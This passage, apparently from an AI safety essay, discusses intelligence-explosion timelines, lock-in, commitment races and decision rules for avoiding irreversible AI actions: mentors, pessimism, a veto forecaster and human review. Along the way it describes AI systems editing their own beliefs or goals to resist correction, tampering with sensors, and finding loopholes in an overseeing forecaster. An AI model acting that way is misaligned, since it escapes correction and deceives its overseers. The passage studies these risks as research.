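| 2 | 4 days | 10 months |

When r is above 1, the time available for observation shrinks as the systems become more powerful. If r is 2, a one-week experiment started just before the tenth doubling would still be running when the system became twice as efficient.

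Forethought's central estimate of r was about 1.2, with wide uncertainty. Forethought estimated a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. In the more extreme case, people would still have most of a year to collect evidence, but not enough time to see the results of a five-year trial that began when the explosion did.

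The main doubt is whether research can speed up this much when part of it can't be hurried. Let s be the share of research time spent waiting for experiments, and suppose everything else becomes 1,000 times faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ 1,000)

If s is 10%, research becomes only about 10 times faster, and if s is 1%, about 91 times faster. OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks, and perhaps a shortage of computing power, to limit its progress more as other obstacles disappear. Forethought expected such bottlenecks to slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent one, because researchers could find ways to learn more from smaller experiments.

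Such a limit would give people more time, but it might not make a system's knowledge of the world grow as fast as its abilities. Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so better software can make them cheaper and faster, but it doesn't do the same for a drug trial or an election. An AI could therefore become far better at mathematics, programming and planning within a year while gaining only one more year of evidence about how people react to what it does.

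Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes November 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. All of the forecasters think an AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that a little below 50%. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

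*AI 2027* described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 550 days. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. An agent that ran one small trial on each day of a 550-day takeoff would have time for the 231 clean results needed under a 1% prior, but not for the 691 needed under a 50% prior.

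These forecasts have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the group had previously expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Eli Lifland's median for an AI that can take over AI research had moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress over the previous 18 months, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who planned to settle a question about AI by 2030 may therefore have much less time than they expected.

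### When people set the pace

Other researchers expect the world to change far more slowly than AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI's effects to take decades because so many things have to go right before a new ability becomes useful across an economy.

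In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

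If they are right, there would be decades in which to correct early beliefs. A system would see the effects of its first recommendations before people adopted its later ones, and any delay by a hospital or ministry would leave more time for evidence to arrive. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself.

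The disagreement depends largely on whether a very capable system could act without anyone's cooperation. *AGI is not a milestone*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes capability from power and rejects the idea of a critical point after which people can't stay in control. A system might be brilliant and still have no laboratory, money or army. This is a sound objection to assuming that intelligence automatically brings a decisive strategic advantage, but it is weaker once people have given a system money and laboratories, or if a destructive act needs little cooperation. Releasing a pathogen, for example, doesn't require the trials and regulatory approval that a new medicine needs before doctors will prescribe it.

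People may also choose to remove some delays. Kapoor and his co-authors ask whether drug testing can become faster, including through computer simulation. Recruiting patients sooner would shorten a trial without losing evidence. Replacing five years of follow-up with a simulation is riskier, especially for a drug unlike any earlier one, because the simulation may leave out whatever would make the drug harmful.

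## Which early choices might be impossible to undo?

A regulator that approves a harmful drug because of a faulty simulation can withdraw it once patients fall ill. Other choices last because nobody can reverse them or nobody wants to. Researchers call this lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at some date if how it would turn out in the long run was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) because it includes rulers who could change course but never will.

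If nobody can reverse a choice based on a mistaken belief, learning the truth comes too late to help. But new evidence might still persuade people or systems in charge who could reverse the choice and merely don't want to, provided it can reach them.

### Destroying something irreplaceable

If a system wipes out a frog species whose genome nobody recorded, no later discovery will bring it back. The system acts on a belief about what the species is worth, and the extinction destroys much of the evidence that could correct that belief, because nobody can test an extinct frog's skin for useful drugs. Keeping tissue samples would preserve some of that evidence and might make it possible to revive the species.

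Human extinction is the extreme case, but how much would be lost in the long run depends on how likely we think it is that another civilization would replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 75% chance that someone would replace us. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would then have only a quarter of the long-run value it would have if nobody could replace us.

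A system that believed this and cared only about the long run would accept about four times as much extinction risk for the same gain as one that considered replacements worthless. Evidence about the replacements might not appear for hundreds of millions of years, when no humans would be alive to see it.

### Rewriting its own beliefs or goals

Bostrom's worry about self-rewriting concerned decision theory, but a system might also edit its beliefs and preferences. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become unshakeably certain of a faith. In Bayesian terms, the zealot sets the probability that the faith is true to exactly 1, so later evidence can't change it.

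Preferences can be self-preserving in a similar way. A person might choose to want to obey a certain teacher and also to want to keep that desire. That person could later learn that the teacher was a fraud and still refuse to change.

It isn't obvious why a capable system would make this edit. Good's theorem implies that an agent normally has no reason to ignore free evidence. MacAskill gives social reasons, such as proving one's loyalty or satisfying a community that demands absolute conviction. People could also reverse the edit by restoring a backup, if they had kept one and still had the power to load it. The edit is therefore most dangerous in a system that nobody else can overrule.

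### Racing to commit

Bargaining gives an agent a stronger reason to bind itself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw away their wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems might be drawn into a similar race to commit first.

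The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. It therefore gains by committing to a course of action before it learns what others have done. The order in which agents learn about one another matters, not the time on a clock. An agent might work out by reasoning alone that a rival has already committed, and would then be under pressure to yield, so further thought can put it at a disadvantage.

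Kokotajlo gives the example of two systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Many years later they meet and go to war because each thinks the other is the bully.

Two respectable ideas of fairness can lead to very different divisions. Suppose two systems must divide 100 units of energy, and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 units each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first receives 67 units and the second 33. If the first system has bound itself to demand 67 and the second to demand 50, their demands total 117 units, more than the 100 available.

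Each commitment depends on a belief about what other agents will accept. The systems get evidence about that belief when they meet, but by then neither can back down.

An agent can also make many commitments at once by becoming "updateless", which means following whatever policy looked best under its prior. This usually leads to the same choices as ordinary updating, since a policy can specify what to do after each observation. The choices can differ when an agent's behaviour in one situation affects how others treat it in another. In those cases the agent keeps weighing the situations by its original probabilities, so the prior's influence never fades. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that such agents revise their priors, and reconsider their commitments, when they become aware of a possibility they had never thought of. That would help an agent that had overlooked the truth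 more than one that had considered it and given it too low a probability.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. Another objection is that any system foolish enough to commit in a hurry would be too foolish to be dangerous, which Kokotajlo hopes is true but wouldn't rely on.

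*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025, argues that an agent doesn't need to rush its commitments. It can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before simulating its rivals. It can also choose penalties that grow with the size of the clash. In the essay's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so the clash wastes only 6% of the pie. Under the same kind of rule, they would have ended up with 20% each if both had demanded 60%, and with nothing if both had demanded two thirds or more.

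The author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent can avoid some fights by yielding to rivals that committed before they could have known it would yield. But if agents generally do this, those that commit blindly to large demands will win again, even though yielding to such rivals seems harmless because they weren't counting on it.

A commenter on the essay suggested deterring greed by refusing unfair offers, even when accepting would leave the refuser better off. In the energy example, the second system could accept the demand for 67 units with a probability just under 75%. The first system would then get slightly less, on average, than the 50 units it could get by asking for half. If it demanded 67 anyway, the two systems would fight about a quarter of the time, which is better than always fighting. This policy might not deter a system that sincerely believed 67 units was fair.

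None of these replies removes the problem, but they suggest that systems could avoid the worst outcomes by studying bargaining before they make binding commitments. The danger seems greatest for a system that commits early, after only a little thought, and regrets it once it understands more.

### Taking and dividing resources

An early lead in technology can become permanent if the leader uses it to claim resources that nobody owns. According to *How to make the future better*, another of MacAskill's 2025 essays, a country or company that took over the solar system's resources might have a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow everyone else without fighting them.

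Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at launch, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

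Such a claim rests on several beliefs, including that nobody already lives there and that the rule for dividing the stars is fair. Evidence about whether anyone lives there would come slowly. At 99% of the speed of light, a craft would take about 1,010 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away, and its first report would take another 1,000 years to come back. If people at home changed their minds, they would have only about ten years after launch to send a radio message that would reach the craft before it arrived. MacAskill suggests that the craft might build a radio telescope to receive further instructions. This would allow later corrections, but it could not restore anything the craft had already destroyed.

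Observing the stars would not show whether the rule for dividing them among their owners was fair. The owners might later come to think it wasn't, but they would also have the most to lose by reopening the question. Agreements that depend on neither side knowing who will win would have the same problem once the winner was clear.

### Fixing values and institutions

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, but they died, their successors disagreed, or outsiders defeated them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything people can, could remove these obstacles. MacAskill summarises their argument with the example of a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution.

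The power first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI control of the police and armed forces, or builds every military and law-enforcement machine to obey the constitution. The AGI doesn't age, so the values survive as long as its software does.

The institution also needs to correct errors. It can store copies of the AGI in many places, so that losing one does no harm. If each copy had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the institution repaired them all every year, the chance that at least two of three copies would be corrupted in the same year would be about three in a million. The chance for at least five of nine copies would be about one in eight trillion. These chances would be much higher if a computer virus could infect every copy.

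The AGIs that do the daily work have to keep learning, and their goals may shift as they learn, even if the original is stored perfectly. The institution can therefore reload the original from time to time and have it check the others. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Finally, outsiders must be unable to overthrow the institution. A single power that dominated the world would have no rivals, but MacAskill thinks a group of countries could also last if defence were much easier than attack, or if AGIs enforced a treaty on all of them. Better forecasting would protect the institution from natural disasters and its own mistakes. If civilization had already made every important discovery, no new invention would upset the balance of power.

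Error correction that preserves an AGI's constitution also preserves any mistakes in it. A constitution that states aims leaves more room for correcting them than one that states conclusions. Suppose the people who write it believe that digital minds can't suffer, and researchers later discover that they can. An AGI instructed to prevent suffering could apply that discovery, but one instructed to treat digital minds as property would continue to do so.

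The people living under such an institution may not want to correct it. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could design a population that would never rebel. A democratic society could also entrench its mistakes if each generation designed the next to share its moral views. Moral arguments might then fail to correct those mistakes, because nobody would be inclined to take them seriously.

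MacAskill adds that a government doesn't need to start with the means to last forever. It might be secure for only 10 years but use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. With a 10% risk in every term, the government would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and would eventually lose power. If the risk started at 10% and halved each term, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

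MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, concedes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in is one of the weaker parts of the case, and calls the main coverage of it "pretty hand-wavy".

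### Would competition or drift undo it?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values settled early would last. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson writes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders indefinitely but often change their values. Software doesn't age either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". Immortal beings could also keep competing with one another. Hanson argues that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

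Hanson's examples show that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. They are weaker evidence about an institution that could reload its founders and ask them to check its work, which no firm or nation has been able to do. Such an institution would still have to apply old instructions to situations its founders never imagined, so its behaviour could change greatly even if the wording of those instructions stayed the same. "Forever" is an exaggeration because of the aliens, but a mistake that lasts a billion years is permanent for most purposes.

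In his book, MacAskill recommends a "long reflection", in which humanity would stay safe and debate its values, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. Hanson argues that an authority strong enough to prevent irreversible actions for that long might never give up its power. Creating such an authority to gain time could therefore be irreversible itself.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how competition could override people's choices. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over land. Competition produced a world of farmers that almost nobody had chosen. Assadi thinks this could happen again unless there is a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular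 figure, but if each of these had a 50% chance of arising when the others had failed, there would be at least a 12.5% chance that competition would determine the future.

Competition could remove a government that had locked in a false belief if that belief put it at a disadvantage, but not every false belief does. A civilization that wrongly denied that digital minds could suffer might outcompete its neighbours by using those minds ruthlessly. Competition also does not restore what an earlier regime destroyed, and it can itself make choices permanent. Hunter-gatherers who regretted the spread of farming, for example, could not get their land back.

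Later reflection is a more promising way to correct a mistake, because even a dictator might have second thoughts. MacAskill thinks this is possible but less likely than in an open society, since a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. Reflection also has to happen while those in power can still take in the evidence and have the resources to act on it.

### Two systems and one belief

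A worked case shows how much can depend on a single belief. Systems A and B both want as many units of resources as possible, and they have seen the same data. Each will meet a rival civilization and divide 100 units with it. One kind of rival rewards early commitment. It gives 70 units to any system that bound itself to demand them before learning about the rival, and 30 to any that didn't. The other kind shares equally with a system that hasn't committed, but fights one that has, which leaves that system with nothing. If p is the probability that the rival rewards early commitment, then

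value of committing = 70p

value of waiting = 30p + 50 × (1 − p)

Committing is better when p is above about 56%. System A's prior is 60%, so it expects 42 units from committing and 38 from waiting, and it commits. System B's prior is 50%, so it expects 35 units from committing and 40 from waiting, and it waits. The log odds of their priors differ by only 0.41 nats, which is the evidence from one toss of a coin that lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Each system then meets its rival and learns the truth.

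| | The rival rewards early commitment | The rival shares equally |
|---|---|---|
| System A has committed | It gets 70 units. It can't lower its demand, but it doesn't want to. | It gets nothing. It understands its mistake but can't withdraw. |
| System B has waited | It gets 30 units. It is too late to commit early to this rival, but not to others. | It gets 50 units. It can still trade, cooperate or commit later. |

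Waiting can also cause a permanent loss. If the rival rewards early commitment, B loses 40 units, nearly as much as the 50 that A loses in the opposite case. With only one encounter, B's choice isn't much safer than A's.

B has an advantage because it can use what it learns. Suppose that ten rivals, all of the same kind, arrive one after another. A commitment counts as early if a system makes it before learning about the particular rival it concerns. After meeting the first rival, B knows what kind they all are and can commit before meeting the second if that would help.

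| | The rivals reward early commitment | The rivals share equally |
|---|---|---|
| Commit at the start | 700 units | 0 units |
| Wait for the first meeting, then decide | 660 units | 500 units |

Committing at the start is now better only when p is above about 93%, so System A would also wait, and both systems would end up with the same amount. But if all ten rivals judged the systems by what they had done before the first meeting, B could not make up for having waited. The threshold would return to 56%, and A would commit again and risk losing 500 units. The difference between the two priors is therefore harmful only when one early choice settles all ten encounters, so that the systems can't apply what they learn in one encounter to the next.

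### What fixed the outcome?

To find out what determined an outcome, one can change a single cause and ask whether the outcome would have changed. Suppose A committed to a single encounter with a rival that shares equally, and got nothing. If A had started with B's prior, it would have waited and received 50 units, so A's prior determined the outcome.

Now suppose A needed at least 60 units for its only project and had no use for a smaller amount. Waiting would bring 30 or 50 units, both worthless to it, so it would commit if there were any chance that the rival was the kind that rewards commitment. Giving it B's prior would change nothing, because its goals would determine the outcome. Better evidence about the rival would help only if it ruled out that kind.

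A rival can also make a system's choices irrelevant. If the other civilization had already taken all 100 units and could defend them, A and B would both get nothing, whatever they believed or wanted.

Chance is harder to separate from the prior. Suppose extensive records showed that 60% of civilizations reward early commitment, and no available evidence indicated which kind A would meet. A's prior of 60% would be well founded. A would still lose everything 40% of the time, but a better-informed reasoner would have made the same bet, so the loss would be bad luck. Without such records, other priors would be just as reasonable, and the 60% would reflect A's starting assumptions. An observer who saw only the loss could not tell the two cases apart.

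More than one cause can pass the test. A's loss depended on both its prior and the rival's policy of fighting, and A would have benefited from the same commitment against a different rival. The test shows which changes would have prevented the loss, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame among the causes.

As with the coin bet, a wrong belief does lasting damage only if it changes the system's choice and that choice prevents later correction. A system that edits a belief to certainty can no longer learn that the belief is wrong. One that adopts a self-protecting preference may learn the truth but no longer want to act on it, and one that makes a binding commitment may want to act but no longer have the power to do so.

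## Which decision rules make early choices depend less on the prior?

Systems A and B both maximised expected utility, so a difference of 0.41 nats between their priors was enough to make them choose differently about an irreversible act. Researchers have proposed rules that would give the agent's prior less influence. An agent might ask a person who already knows the answer, or plan for the worst world it still considers plausible. Its makers might also let another system or a human reviewer block its plans.

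### Asking someone who knows

No rule for choosing between the two doors does well in both environments, but the problem disappears if the agent can hand the choice to someone who knows which door is good. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a theorem based on this idea. At each step, the agent either acts itself or lets an advisor act while it watches. The advisor must never enter a trap, and its chance of taking the best long-run action must always exceed some fixed minimum. It can still perform quite badly, and even an advisor that picked at random among the safe actions could qualify.

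The agent starts with a finite list of equally probable hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. Periodically, it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. Such an action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

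When such an agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, Kosoy's upper bound on its average regret per step falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. But making the agent's list of hypotheses ten times as long raises the bound more than thirtyfold, and the theorem does not apply if the true environment is missing from the list.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that considers every computable environment instead of a short list. It lets its mentor take over when it expects to learn a lot by watching. Its chance of asking for help falls to zero over time, and its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each tile had a one-in-five chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and earned more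 reward than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

Mentee explores as safely as its mentor does, but this guarantee doesn't cover the rest of its behaviour. When it isn't asking its mentor, it acts on its own beliefs and may walk into a trap that it wrongly considers harmless. An agent that gives a danger a probability of 0.01% expects to gain at most about 0.001 nats of information about whether the danger is real, compared with 0.69 nats for an agent that starts at 50%. Since Mentee is less likely to ask when it expects to learn less, it is least likely to ask about the dangers it most underestimates.

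Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a stricter goal. In their model, each step has some chance of passing without a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these chances, and regret is the amount by which the agent's product falls short of the mentor's. The agent never observes the chances, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. It can apply an answer about case x′ to a similar case x, because they assume that

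safety lost by using the answer for x′ in case x ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant. Even with this help, their first theorem is negative. If the agent asks on an ever smaller share of steps as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. It is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the cases into many small groups, so that an answer about one group is no guide to the others. Suppose a million steps are spread evenly over 10,000 groups, there are two possible actions, and the mentor answers 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 groups get no answer. The agent has to guess on about 900,000 steps and gets about 450,000 of them wrong. If L is 1, a wrong guess can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so

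chance of avoiding catastrophe ≈ exp(−450,000 ÷ 40,000) = exp(−11.25) ≈ 1 in 77,000

No single mistake matters much here, but there are too many of them.

The solution is to assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class, and that this class is too limited to fit every possible pattern of answers. Two measures of this limit are the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, and at least one must be finite. If the condition is met through the VC dimension, the cases also must not be too concentrated. The agent then learns to predict the mentor, and asks for help whenever no earlier case that supports its prediction is close enough to the current one. Both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

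*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions change the situations they face later, and which must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. It compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an agent that goes through the wrong door keeps falling further behind forever, a mistake that asymptotic optimality would not penalize.

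This guarantee takes effect very slowly. If describing a situation takes n numbers, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

share of steps on which the agent asks ∝ 1 ÷ T^(1 ÷ (2n + 2))

To cut that share tenfold, T must grow by a factor of 10,000 when n is 1, and by a factor of 10^22 when n is 10. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce how many questions the agent asks.

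### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with deliberate pessimism. The agent ranks possible worlds by posterior probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these worlds is highest. It asks the mentor if a policy like the mentor's might do much better, or if every policy could turn out worthless.

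The act in the earlier example gains 1 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous. With β at 99.999%, agents that start with a 0.01%, 1% or 50% probability of disaster all keep the dangerous world under consideration and decline, although the first would have acted at once under expected utility theory. They accept the act once clean trials push the probability of the dangerous world below 0.001%, which takes about 230, 690 and 1,150 trials respectively. An expected utility maximizer with the same priors would need the same numbers of trials if the possible loss were 100,000, so pessimism in this simple case has the same effect as multiplying the loss by 100. The three agents now agree at the start, but they still differ by hundreds of trials on when to accept the act.

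Cohen and Hutter's main theorem covers events that have never happened, including ones the designers couldn't describe. For any such event E, imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. While the agent keeps this twin among its plausible worlds, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so it does something else or asks the mentor. The punishing world that trapped an agent with a dogmatic prior protects people here. Provided the agent's worlds include ones complex enough to recognise E, the theorem simplifies to

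chance that the agent ever causes E first ≤ (1 − β) ÷ prior probability of the twin

If the twin's prior is one in a million, setting β to 99.999999% keeps the chance at or below 1%. But under a universal prior, the twin could easily have a probability of 1 in 10^178, and 1 − β would have to be 1 in 10^180 to give the same limit. Cohen and Hutter answer that the mentor could control the agent for a long time first, so that the real world had a high probability by the time the agent took over.

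This helps, but supervised experience can't change the odds between the real world and its twin before E happens. If specifying E takes 30 extra bits, the twin stays about a billion times less probable, and an agent with β at 99% may ignore it. The designers have to set β high enough to cover the least obvious danger they care about.

A pessimistic agent can still be useful, because it eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and sometimes more. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2, the agent learns to prefer the better one. The larger obstacle is that nobody has a practical algorithm for running a powerful agent of this kind.

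Infra-Bayesian theory, which Kosoy and others introduced in 2020, is selective about where it applies pessimism. Where an agent has grounds for assigning probabilities, it averages as usual. Where it has none, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty, it keeps a set of possibilities without weights and values each policy by the worst of them:

value of a policy = lowest expected value under any possibility in the set

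When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent also records the value it would have gained there, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. If every set has only one member, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, it chose between two arms of a slot machine whose chances of paying could change every round. The first arm's chance was always between 30% and 70%, and the second's between 40% and 80%. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed it at least a 40% chance of a payout. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the chances, and some priors favour the first arm. The drawback is that the infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling the second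 arm even if the first had paid better for a thousand rounds, because an adversary might be trying to lure it into switching.

The trap experiment shows the benefits and drawbacks of this caution more clearly. One arm gave a reward of 1 with a 70% chance and the other with a 30% chance, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm could also produce a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents in the table were "greedy", meaning they always pulled the arm that currently looked best.

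| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior for "risky" | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior for "risky" | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior for "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the dangerous setting, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the correct prior, without being given the frequency of risky worlds. Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, since 64.5% of its runs still ended in catastrophe.

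The reported losses fit a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If q is the probability that the world is risky, the better-paying arm is then worth 0.7 − 10q per pull, and the other arm is worth 0.3. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays better will pull it whenever q is below 4%, and each uneventful pull makes the agent slightly more confident that the world is safe.

The same figure shows that avoiding the higher-reward arm is better on average only if more than 4% of worlds really are risky. Designers who choose the worst-case rule don't need to know whether the share is 10% or 99%, but they are still assuming it is above 4%, unless they consider the loss too terrible to average against gains in other worlds.

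### A forecaster with a veto

A powerful agent might not need to be cautious if a separate system could block its dangerous acts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers several theories that are equally compatible with the data, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The average of their forecasts of harm will be too low if the correct theory is one of a minority that predict high risk, but the highest forecast can't be lower than the correct one.

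Real theories are not equally plausible, so the forecaster keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and every likelier one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the forecaster keeps

provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

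Unlike most of the convergence theorems, this one gives protection starting with the first observation. The forecaster only needs to have kept the true theory on its list, even if it can't yet tell which theory is true. The guarantee still depends on the prior, because the right choice of α depends on how much prior probability the true theory has, which nobody knows. If the forecaster gave it one in a million, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below one in 20 million, and the forecaster would have to take a great many theories seriously.

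Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. There were 1,024 theories, all equally probable at first, so a 95% guarantee needed an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the forecaster blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the forecaster did about as well as one that averaged the theories.

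The result also depends on how people divide a danger into theories. Suppose a hundred theories each have a probability of 0.005%, and all predict, for different reasons, that an act will be disastrous. The total risk is 0.5%. With α at 0.01%, the forecaster discards every theory and allows the act. Cohen and Hutter's agent, with β at 99.99%, would keep 99 of the hundred, because β limits the total probability it can leave out.

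The forecaster may also help against an agent that tampers with the evidence. Data can't distinguish "this act causes harm" from "the sensors record harm" until the sensors fail. With a small enough α, the forecaster keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Bengio and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes overcaution and the possibility that the agent will learn to find loopholes in the forecaster. Bengio later founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a system called "Scientist AI" for this kind of role.

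### Simplified reasoning and human review

Bostrom suggested, less formally, a simplified form of rationality in which the AI would ignore esoteric arguments, including some that might be valid, until it had worked out a better decision theory. It would not change its plans in response to the possibility that simulated beings were manipulating its prior, or commit itself early in case a distant rival had already done so. This would keep several strange arguments from leading it to act irreversibly. Bostrom left open whether anyone could make the approach work.

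However, ignoring an argument isn't neutral. In the example about the length of humanity's future, a system that ignored how early it was born would leave the long future at 50%, as SIA does, so its builders would have favoured one side of the dispute without meaning to. They would also have to decide in advance which arguments were too strange to act on.

Ratification, in which people review a plan before the AI carries it out, has a clearer benefit. Bostrom's example is an oracle that forecasts what a more powerful AI would do, so that people can look at the forecast before they launch it. Suppose that reviewers reject 90% of dangerous acts and 5% of safe ones. Their approval then provides

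ln(0.95 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 2.25 nats

of evidence that an act is safe, about as much as 225 of the clean trials in the earlier example. That is not enough for an agent that starts at 50% and needs 6.9 nats. But it makes a large difference to the agent that starts at 0.01%. With compulsory review, that agent goes ahead with a dangerous act only 10% of the time, instead of every time. Review forces the system to face a check that its own prior would have told it to skip. A second reviewer who reads the same forecast will add much less than another 2.25 nats, since both will probably miss the same things.

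Reviewing a plan is also harder than setting an example. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions because they are too complex to find by chance. A person who is safe to imitate might therefore still be a poor reviewer of plans that an agent invents itself.

### Which dangers does the agent consider?

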